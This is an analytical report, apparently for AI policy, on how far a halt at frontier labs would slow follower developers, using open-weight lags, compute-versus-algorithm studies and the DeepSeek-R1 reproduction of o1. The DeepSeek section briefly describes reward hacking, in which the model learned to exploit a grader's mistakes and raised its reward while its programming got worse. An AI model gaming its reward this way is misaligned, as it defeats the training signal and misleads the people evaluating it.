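All these figures compare publicly available models, but frontier labs often have better ones in-house. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the company released Fable. If a frontier lab keeps a model in-house for 114 days and an open-weight model matches it four months after its release, the open-weight model trails the original capability by almost eight months. Followers also hold models back before release, but outsiders don't know for how long.

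If a restriction made frontier labs stop training tomorrow, they would already have unreleased models that followers could not study or query. Followers might therefore be several months further behind than the published lag suggests.

The lag also depends on which companies choose to publish their weights. Meta made the leading open-weight models until 2024, but in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. On 20 April, the best open-weight model was five months behind by the simple comparison of scores. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag would have been two and a half months, even though Meta's engineers would have known no more than they did.

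Alibaba also kept the weights of its Qwen 3.6 Plus private that spring, but this made little difference to the lag because Z.ai released the slightly better GLM-5.1 a week later. But by July, Alibaba had promised to release the weights of a larger model, Qwen 3.8 Max, according to *Open-weights AI models have become good enough*.

Other companies have moved towards openness. Mozilla reports that a major American lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that the US government debated banning them and decided against it. Axios reports that Nvidia is expanding its family of open models because it expects customisable AI to increase its chip sales. Even so, very few companies release the leading open models. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes a timeline of important open-weight releases, and all its entries for 2026 come from Z.ai and Moonshot. If those two stopped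 publishing weights, the measured lag would start growing at once, although Chinese companies would be no less capable. That would delay wide access, but not the development of the most capable model.

### A frontier that barely moved

These lags cannot show how well followers would do without leading labs to follow. A past period of slow progress at the frontier gives a hint.

Cloutier and colleagues describe how OpenAI spent more than a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023 making it cheaper and faster rather than much more capable. Open-weight models gained on it steadily during that time, and in July 2024 Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model. Seven weeks later OpenAI released o1-preview, a major advance that put open-weight models behind again.

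Seven weeks is too short to conclude that followers could not have made that advance themselves. The frontier labs had also been working on reasoning all along, which they would not be doing under a real halt. Meta, the follower that caught up, was not typical either. Epoch AI estimates that it used nearly twice as much compute to train Llama 3.1 405B as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which few followers could afford today.

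The best recent open-weight models suggest followers can make a lot of progress with known methods. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes that model's strength to good execution in familiar areas such as data, algorithms and training tasks, rather than to a new idea. Chinese labs also build on one another's published work, which Lambert considers a major advantage over Silicon Valley, where technical secrets spread mostly through conversations between friends. That exchange would continue if the American labs slowed down. Lambert still thinks open-weight models could take the lead only through a fundamental innovation, such as a hundredfold cut in training costs, and considers this less likely than another few years of catching up.

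## Statistical studies of compute, shared knowledge and company secrets

A developer can build a better model by using more compute, by applying methods the whole field knows, or by applying methods nobody else has. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), three MIT researchers try to separate these contributions for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which is nearly the opposite view.

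### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues use each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They estimate training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Then they fit the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + company + residual.

Here y is the score after a correction for guessing, and C is the training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for the last few points on a test being harder to gain than points in the middle. The period term is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures progress shared across the field. The company term is the same for all of one company's models, so it captures any lasting advantage, such as better data, better engineering or a strong model to learn from. This advantage is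 the "secret sauce" in the paper's title. The residual is what is specific to a single model.

The estimate of b is 0.79, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%. An effect of size e from any other term is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(e/b). The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Shared progress therefore multiplied effective compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

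All ten major companies used compute more efficiently than small developers did, by a factor of 2.3 for DeepSeek up to about 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. Within the same company, a model at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjustments for compute and date.

Across the full sample, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, company effects explain 14%, and the residual makes up almost half. Company effects reach 34% in one subsample of major companies. Shared progress explains at most 10% in any sample, but this doesn't make it unimportant, because progress that benefits everyone at the same time does little to explain why one model scores higher than another.

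Changes over time matter more to the question of delay than differences between models. Mertens and colleagues break down two such changes. One is the rise in the best score from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). The other is the fall in the compute needed for a modest score of 15%, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
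|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company effect | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best model's training compute grew about 5,000-fold, which alone would predict a larger improvement than the one observed. The compute needed to reach the modest score fell 50-fold among major companies, with shared progress and company effects contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. This evidence suggests that better methods mostly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities, and that new capabilities come from larger training runs.

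### Problems with the frontier figure

The result for the best models depends on uncertain compute figures. For GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues use an outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.AI. OpenAI released the model in February 2025, and the largest training runs probably only passed 10^26 FLOP that year, so the estimate looks far too high. If the true figure is a tenth as large, the contribution of compute drops from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the improvement.

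Mertens and colleagues also repeat the analysis without these outside estimates. The best model is then DeepSeek-V3, to which they assign about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. But Epoch AI estimates only 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. The higher figure matches a calculation with all 671 billion of V3's weights. V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights (37 billion) for each token, and this probably explains the difference. With Epoch AI's figure and the same b, compute would account for less than a third of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to V3, instead of about four fifths. This is only a rough check, because correcting every such model would also change b. The same problem would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why its company factor is the lowest of the ten.

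Compute also seems to matter less among large models. For the 61 larger models from major companies, ten times as much compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds, while shared progress adds 0.80. By the same formula, shared progress was equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 50, instead of 7.5. Both numbers are imprecise, but these 61 models most resemble those at the frontier.

The company effects are least certain for the labs that a restriction would target. OpenAI's effect is equivalent to about ten times the compute, but its standard error is so large that values from a fifth to 500 times would fit the data. A company effect also doesn't have to come from a secret, because a company can keep an advantage through its staff or data even if it publishes its methods. Conversely, if several leading labs discover the same trick and all keep it private, some of the benefit will show up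 as shared progress.

Many of the models are also related. The leaderboard behind most of the data contains 770 models built on 211 base models, so a small developer's apparent efficiency may reflect the work of the company whose weights it started from. Similarly, Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and retraining it, but the compute figure appears to cover only the retraining.

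### How fast efficiency grows

Other studies measure only how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls. An early one, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

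Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a wider range of tests, placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Their method is much like CAISI's and also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. Comparing the frontier models' capabilities with their training compute shows how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. According to Epoch AI's summary of the work, also titled *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls about sixfold each year.

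In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and better recipes to using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the total gain over six years is 44-fold.

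| Source | Years | Fixed result | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | Image recognition | 1.7× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Text prediction | 2.8× |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Ten fairly easy benchmarks, small models | 1.9× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | up to 2025 | Many benchmarks, frontier models | about 6× |

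The yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is their factor of 7.5 spread over about 19 months, the time between the midpoints of their first and last periods. Their subsample of large models would give about 11-fold a year. The highest rates come from large, recent models and the lowest from small ones, which suggests that many innovations help more at larger scale.

### Removing innovations one at a time

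Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this directly with ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They replaced one component of a small modern transformer with an older version, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Together, the improvements since the LSTM, the leading network design before the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

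That is far from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 compute levels gives a factor of 352. In 2022, DeepMind published a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which adds a factor of 3.7. The smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360, of which the transformer and DeepMind's rule account for 88% on a logarithmic scale.

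The total depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and a slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the result considerably. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had searched data on past models for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible. But such gains would explain why small-scale experiments show so little progress. At 10^16 FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

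Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, so both of the big innovations were public knowledge. Followers were free to use them, but those with little compute gained much less. Having little compute also makes it harder to find the next innovation, since a method that works only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

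The rate of progress also depends on the baseline method. Suppose developers add a mixture of experts to the transformer, which makes it twice as efficient at every scale, and then keep increasing compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because each larger run increases the transformer's advantage, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer.

Some of the fast efficiency growth that a lab reports may therefore come from growth in its compute. Davidson thinks this effect is small in practice, because companies probably compare each model with one from a few months or a year earlier (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In an invented example, a company uses 10^25 FLOP for its best model in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 in 2026. It would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model with the old methods, so efficiency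 seems to have risen about threefold. If the company tests the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the gain is 2.5-fold.

### Anthropic's disclosure

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December 2026, reports the pretraining losses of Anthropic's models. These losses measure how badly each model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI had published the same kind of figures two weeks earlier as a possible basis for limits on frontier models.

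Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. Legal thresholds of 10^26 FLOP would therefore miss many of these models. Kaplan thinks a developer could remain at the frontier without exceeding that amount in a single run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article, explains that Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

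The disclosure doesn't rule out some much larger runs. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that "most" models could exclude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest. If those took several times 10^26 FLOP, compute still helped determine the very top of the range.

The published figures clearly show how much reinforcement learning can add. The table combines losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Losses are comparable only within a company, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured them on different text.

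| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although the two are almost equally good at predicting text. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

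The pretraining loss of Anthropic's models also fell, from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. At least part of the drop probably came from better methods and data, if Anthropic kept most of its training runs below 10^26 FLOP.

### Whether both can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period and models. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, because the researchers didn't know how much compute these use while answering. The last frontier model in their data, GPT-4.5, was OpenAI's big attempt to improve by scaling up pretraining. But o1, which came out earlier, scores higher on both Anthropic's index and the scale of Ho and colleagues. When Mertens and colleagues included ten reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained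 the largest factor.

Reinforcement learning became much more important near the end of the period they studied. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and links the speedup to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A study that ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models would miss most of this.

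The reliance on a single benchmark probably matters less. When Mertens and colleagues used a mathematics test instead, shared progress multiplied effective compute by 11 rather than 7.5, and some company effects grew. But compute still explained 73% of the best model's performance.

Errors in the compute figures probably matter more. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said outsiders have often overestimated the compute used for Claude. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on such estimates for the large closed models. If the estimates are too high for the best models, a regression will attribute to compute some of the gains that came from better methods.

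The two sides also compare different sets of models. Mertens and colleagues compare models whose compute differs more than a thousandfold, so compute is bound to explain a lot of the difference between them. Kaplan's claim about recent growth rests largely on models from one company that were mostly below 10^26 FLOP. If compute per training run hardly grows, it can't explain much of the improvement, even if more compute would have helped a lot.

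Both studies also count only the compute used to train the model itself, and leave out the thousands of experiments behind a better algorithm. Progress that looks purely algorithmic can therefore come from experimental compute, and a lab could have the best algorithms because it has the most chips.

The evidence suggests that compute drove much of AI progress up to early 2025, though probably less than 80–90% of it, and that better methods have contributed more since. The forecaster's essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes 60–80% of progress to algorithms, which is plausible but only a guess.

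### What this means for a restriction

If training compute matters most, widely spread knowledge weakens a restriction less, because followers would still lack the chips to train the next model. Restricting the few labs that have enough would then cause a long delay, at least until others obtained as many.

If private algorithms matter most, the delay depends on how well the labs keep their secrets. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that labs consider some of these secrets valuable. OpenAI's chief scientist, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), acknowledged that publishing even the losses gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A restriction that required leading labs to explain their methods to outsiders could therefore speed up the labs behind them.

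It is hard to say how long such secrets last. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread begun in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. It suggests that this is because Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, even a leading lab took about a year to get the full benefit of a rival's approach. But DeepSeek came close to o1 on some tests in four months, so copying a first result may be much quicker than learning to use a method on a large scale.

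If shared algorithms matter most, restricting a few labs would do little to slow AI progress, because everyone else would keep getting more from each chip. This is why backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres.

But a regression can show that the whole field became more efficient without showing who made the discoveries. If frontier labs made most of them, a restriction would slow the shared progress too.

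The experiments by Patel and Han give a rough estimate of how fast efficiency can improve through public knowledge alone. The public recipes and datasets they tested improved efficiency 1.9-fold a year, against about sixfold for frontier models. On a logarithmic scale, the public rate is about 35% of the frontier rate, close to the lower estimates of follower speed. This figure is probably too low in that it excludes any gains that appear only in models trained with more than the 10^19 FLOP used in the experiments, but it is also too high in that the public recipes include ideas published by the frontier labs.

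## Cases in which outsiders reproduced closed results

Outside developers have reproduced several well-known AI systems whose makers did not release the finished model, the code or the method. In the four cases below, the first close reproduction came four months to two years after the original became public, counting months in which nobody was trying to reproduce it.

| Original | What its maker had published | Reproduction | Time taken | Staff and compute | How close it came |
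|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Detailed paper, no weights | OPT-175B, by Meta | 23 months | 11 people, about $6 million of compute | About equally good |
| AlphaFold 2 (Google DeepMind, 2020) | Outline of the method | RoseTTAFold, by the University of Washington | Within 7 months | Small academic team | Close, but less accurate |
| AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind, 2024) | Detailed paper, no code | Chai-1, by Chai Discovery | 4 months | Small start-up | Similar on several tests |
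| o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | Announcement with sample answers | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 months | 18 core researchers, $294,000 of compute on top of an existing model | Level in mathematics, weaker on factual questions |

### GPT-3

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers obtained models like GPT-3. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and sold access to it, but did not release the weights. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later, but held back its paper for about nine months. Meta completed the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3 in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. The study identifies only one other attempt to copy it, by the volunteer group EleutherAI, which had not succeeded.

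Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original. The study estimates that OpenAI spent $12 million on computing for GPT-3's final training run, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. That is well above the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues give. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million. Meta had newer chips, up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and could use methods and software that others had published in the meantime.

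The final run was only about a quarter of the total computing cost in both projects, $49 million for OpenAI and $6 million for Meta. Meta knew from the start that a model of this kind would work, but still seems to have used around 70% of its compute on trials and failed runs. These figures are all rough estimates.

Compute was the main obstacle for groups trying to copy GPT-3, followed by a shortage of experienced engineers. On average, a project to build a GPT-3-like model spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Skill and money could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for compute, only the best three to seven labs could have copied GPT-3, because a team would have had to get nearly everything right the first time. With $10 million, about four people with two years of relevant experience between them would have been enough.

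Rethink Priorities is 85% confident that no university group, very small company or volunteer group built a model comparable to GPT-3 on its own in the two years after GPT-3 came out. The method was public throughout, and it helped Google and DeepMind within months, but it was of little use to anyone without millions of dollars.

### AlphaFold

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 at a protein-structure prediction contest in late 2020 and published the full method and code the following July. By then, David Baker's group at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold from the outline DeepMind had given at the contest. Epoch AI treats this as a case of outsiders coming close to matching a closed result with little public information.

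DeepMind published a paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 but at first withheld the code, offering scientists a limited web service instead. Chai Discovery released its own version of the model in September, and researchers at MIT released another, Boltz-1, in November. DeepMind released the AlphaFold 3 code to academics that month.

These systems need far less compute than a large language model. Their main training data, a collection of known protein structures, is public, and many of the people who understand the problem best work at universities. The reproductions therefore show how quickly outsiders can move when compute isn't the obstacle, but for frontier language models it usually is.

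### What OpenAI gave away about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives no algorithm, but a careful reader could learn a lot from it.

OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. It also named the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, which is the text the model writes while working through a problem. Two charts showed accuracy rising steadily with the compute used for this training and with the time the model spent thinking. Rivals therefore knew how large the gains were, how to use their chips to pursue them, and that the gains had not yet run out.

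The announcement called the training "highly data-efficient", which suggested that developers might not need vast numbers of problems. It also included full chains of thought for several hard problems, so rivals could see how a successful model reasoned, including how it identified its mistakes and tried another approach.

OpenAI didn't say how it scored the model's attempts, how large the model was or which problems it trained on. It also showed users only a summary of each chain of thought, and gave "competitive advantage" as one reason.

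Outsiders went through the text almost sentence by sentence. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* concluded that scaling up the system must have taken a lot of work. *o1 a technical primer* argued that o1 has learned to search within its own chain of thought rather than running a separate search through possible answers.

Other clues could reasonably have led a rival to guess that the secret was instead a good grader or a search procedure. Cloutier and colleagues mention that OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that search ahead. OpenAI also reported in the announcement that o1 reached 93% on AIME when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 of its answers. DeepSeek tried both a grader and a search procedure.

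### What DeepSeek had to find out

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe their failures as well as the method that worked.

One failed approach was the process reward model, a second network that grades each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step and to judge whether it was correct. The model being trained would also learn to exploit the grader's mistakes (reward hacking). Retraining the grader to prevent this took more compute and complicated the procedure.

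They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind had used in its Go program AlphaGo. The model splits an answer into parts and explores different ways to continue from each one, guided by a network that estimates which partial answers are promising. Text allows far more continuations than a board game, so the researchers limited the number, but the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre answers. They also struggled to train a good enough network to guide the search.

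Early experiments with small models also failed. Models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights made no real progress on AIME and started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning worked well only with models of 32 billion weights or more.

The successful method was simpler. DeepSeek gave problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic to the base version of its V3 model. The model earned rewards for correct final answers, which a program checked, and for using the required format, but its reasoning was not graded.

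To turn rewards into training, DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO, which its researchers had published earlier in 2024. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r₁₆. Answer i then gets the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of all 16 rewards).

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If four of the 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. The usual alternative, PPO, needs another network about as large as the model to predict the rewards.

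This training raised the model's AIME score from 16% to 78%. But the resulting model, R1-Zero, wrote answers that were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To fix this, the researchers trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then selected about 600,000 good samples of reasoning, added 200,000 on other subjects, and trained again. In the last round they also used a learned grader for helpfulness. When they used it for too long, the grader's scores kept rising while the model got worse at programming, so they limited it to the final 400 of 1,700 training steps.

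The reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800 chips for a little over eleven days in total. At $2 per chip-hour, this and the preparation of training samples cost $294,000. That excludes V3 itself and the earlier experiments, so it is what the last step costs a company that already has a strong base model and knows what to do.

| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
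| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9% | 39% | 79% | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50% | 59% | 76% | 72% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 39% | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 16% | 50% | 62% | 53% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38% | 25% | 47% | 30% |

R1 matched o1 most closely in mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. It was far behind on factual questions, which depend more on what a model learned in pretraining. Cloutier and colleagues claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and on their tests only its later update matched o1-preview. The reproduction therefore took four months if closely matching o1 in mathematics is enough, or 8.5 months if it also had to match o1-preview on those tests.

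DeepSeek also had a head start, because it had nearly finished V3 and had already published GRPO. OpenAI's models may have helped a little too. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models, though they say they did not add any on purpose. To test whether the method works without such help, they applied it to a small mathematics model from August 2024, the month before o1 came out. The resulting model scored 22% on AIME, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. This is good evidence that the basic method didn't require o1's outputs, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek would have pursued it so hard if o1 had never appeared.

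### Why it helps to know that something works

Epoch AI describes "four minute mile" effects, in which other labs see one lab make a breakthrough, realise they can do it too, and put their effort into the same thing. The name refers to the running record that others soon matched after someone broke it.

In an invented example, a lab has ten plausible ideas, one of which works, and needs two months to test each. If it tries them in random order, it takes 11 months on average to find and test the right one. If a rival's announcement narrows the choice to two, the average is three months. Training the final model takes another three months in both cases, so the announcement cuts the total from 14 months to six.

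An announcement also changes how researchers interpret a failed experiment. If they know the goal is reachable, they will look for a bug or try a larger model. DeepSeek's small models failed repeatedly, and a lab with no sign that reasoning could be trained this way might well have given up.

Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated compute and free software. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips. They mainly lacked the insight that such models were so useful and that making them larger would improve them so predictably.

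The study estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its work on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made one of the two discoveries about six months later, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to do so. A restriction on all the frontier labs would also hold them back, so followers might wait considerably longer for the next discovery of this kind.

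For reasoning models the wait might have been shorter. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024, before o1, every major lab was publishing research on letting models use more compute while they answer. Some of the models that followed o1 would probably have been developed without it, but later.

Followers who know what works still have to run most of the experiments themselves. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though both have plenty of American results to copy. It doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, partly because the frontier labs read the followers' papers too.

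### Researchers who change employers

Researchers carry tacit knowledge both into and out of the leading labs. Epoch AI finds that people often leave labs with a lot of compute for labs with less, but also go the other way, especially from universities into industry. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. These are general observations without figures, but they suggest that the leaders gain at least as much from such moves as they lose.

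A lab doesn't lose its knowledge when researchers leave. Cloutier and colleagues recall that many researchers left Meta for Mistral in 2023, yet that summer Meta still released Llama 2, the first open model to approach the frontier.

According to the author list in a later version of the R1 paper, none of the 18 core contributors had left DeepSeek, and five of the more than 150 others had. Few of the people who built R1 had taken their experience elsewhere, but DeepSeek had already shared much of what they had learned by publishing the method.

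None of this shows how many months a company saves by hiring a researcher from a frontier lab. The inside knowledge these researchers have now goes out of date quickly. If the frontier labs stopped developing new models, that knowledge would stay valuable for longer, and each departure to a lab behind the frontier would matter more.

### Slow cases and lasting secrets

These examples are skewed toward fast successes. People write about R1 because it appeared quickly, while a lab that fails to copy a rival's result has little reason to announce it. Rethink Priorities knew of two deliberate attempts to copy GPT-3, one of which had failed. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3's publication, Rethink Priorities was still 90% confident that nobody could freely download a clearly better model.

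Later models could also take a long time to match. OpenAI began offering GPT-3.5 Turbo in early 2023, and no open-weight model passed it on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues until July 2024. Money and a published method don't guarantee success. Meta had plenty of chips and could read DeepSeek's paper, but its next model, Llama 4 Maverick, was a disappointment in the spring of 2025.

More recent cases are harder to judge. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead and others then reverse-engineer its advances. They report similar scores for the agent models of 2026, but those scores don't show whether Moonshot and Z.ai found the same methods as Anthropic, found different ones or trained on Claude's answers.

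The labs behave as if they have secrets worth keeping. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the key evidence from METR's November 2026 assessment. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions about risk and to say whether they depended on the removed material, but some of that material was hard to describe without revealing it. That would make sense if part of the secret is which approaches work, since a single sentence could then save a rival months of experiments.

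A company can overestimate how much its secrets protect it, though. OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought partly to protect its lead, and DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics four months later. A lab also loses very little by withholding information, so it may do so even when the benefit is doubtful.

Anthropic's Mythos may be a better test than o1, because outsiders know much less about how it was developed. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the model's jump in capability, quotes Anthropic attributing the gains to its human researchers rather than to help from AI. Anthropic calls its interviews with those researchers its most direct evidence, but also "the piece we are least able to substantiate publicly". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the open-weight models' later progress in hacking came from rediscovering Anthropic's methods while the company keeps those methods private.

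## What followers gain by training on frontier models' outputs

A follower that can't discover how a rival built a model can still ask the model questions and train on the answers. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. If most Chinese progress came from such copying, a slowdown at the frontier labs would also slow the Chinese developers. Copying probably saves followers a lot of compute, but they seem able to make progress without copying.

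### Learning from probabilities and from text

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. In distillation as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean defined it in 2015, one model (the student) learns to match all the probabilities of another (the teacher). If the teacher gives token w the probability q(w) and the student gives it p(w), training minimises

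loss = −Σ q(w) × ln p(w),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the two models agree.

A company that sells access to its model usually shows customers only the text. The student then learns from the single token w* that the teacher picked, and the loss is −ln p(w*). Suppose a teacher completes a sentence about a patient with "flu" half the time, "a cold" 30% of the time and "hay fever" 20% of the time. The original method passes on all three probabilities at once, whereas a sample of text contains only one answer. Averaged over many samples, the two losses are equal, so the student can learn the same thing from text but needs more examples.

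The original method of distillation needs a model's output probabilities, so it doesn't work through a service that hides them from customers, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. "Distillation" now mostly means training on a model's text. The most valuable text is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google followed OpenAI in hiding this reasoning, probably because it feared distillation.

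### Smaller copies of DeepSeek-R1

The clearest experiment comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The training set had 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens. The use of written examples suggests that DeepSeek trained the models on text, although Epoch AI classes this as distillation with full probabilities. The results therefore probably apply to followers who see only a rival's answers.

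| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5, distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH, a set of mostly easier competition problems, but only about 70% as high on AIME and GPQA. GPQA offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%, and the smallest model does little better than that. The students are smaller relative to R1 than the table suggests, since R1 has about 20 times as many total parameters as the largest student.

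Small models gained far more from training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) than from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's small mathematics model reached 22% on AIME through reinforcement learning, while its distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5%. The two started from different models, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

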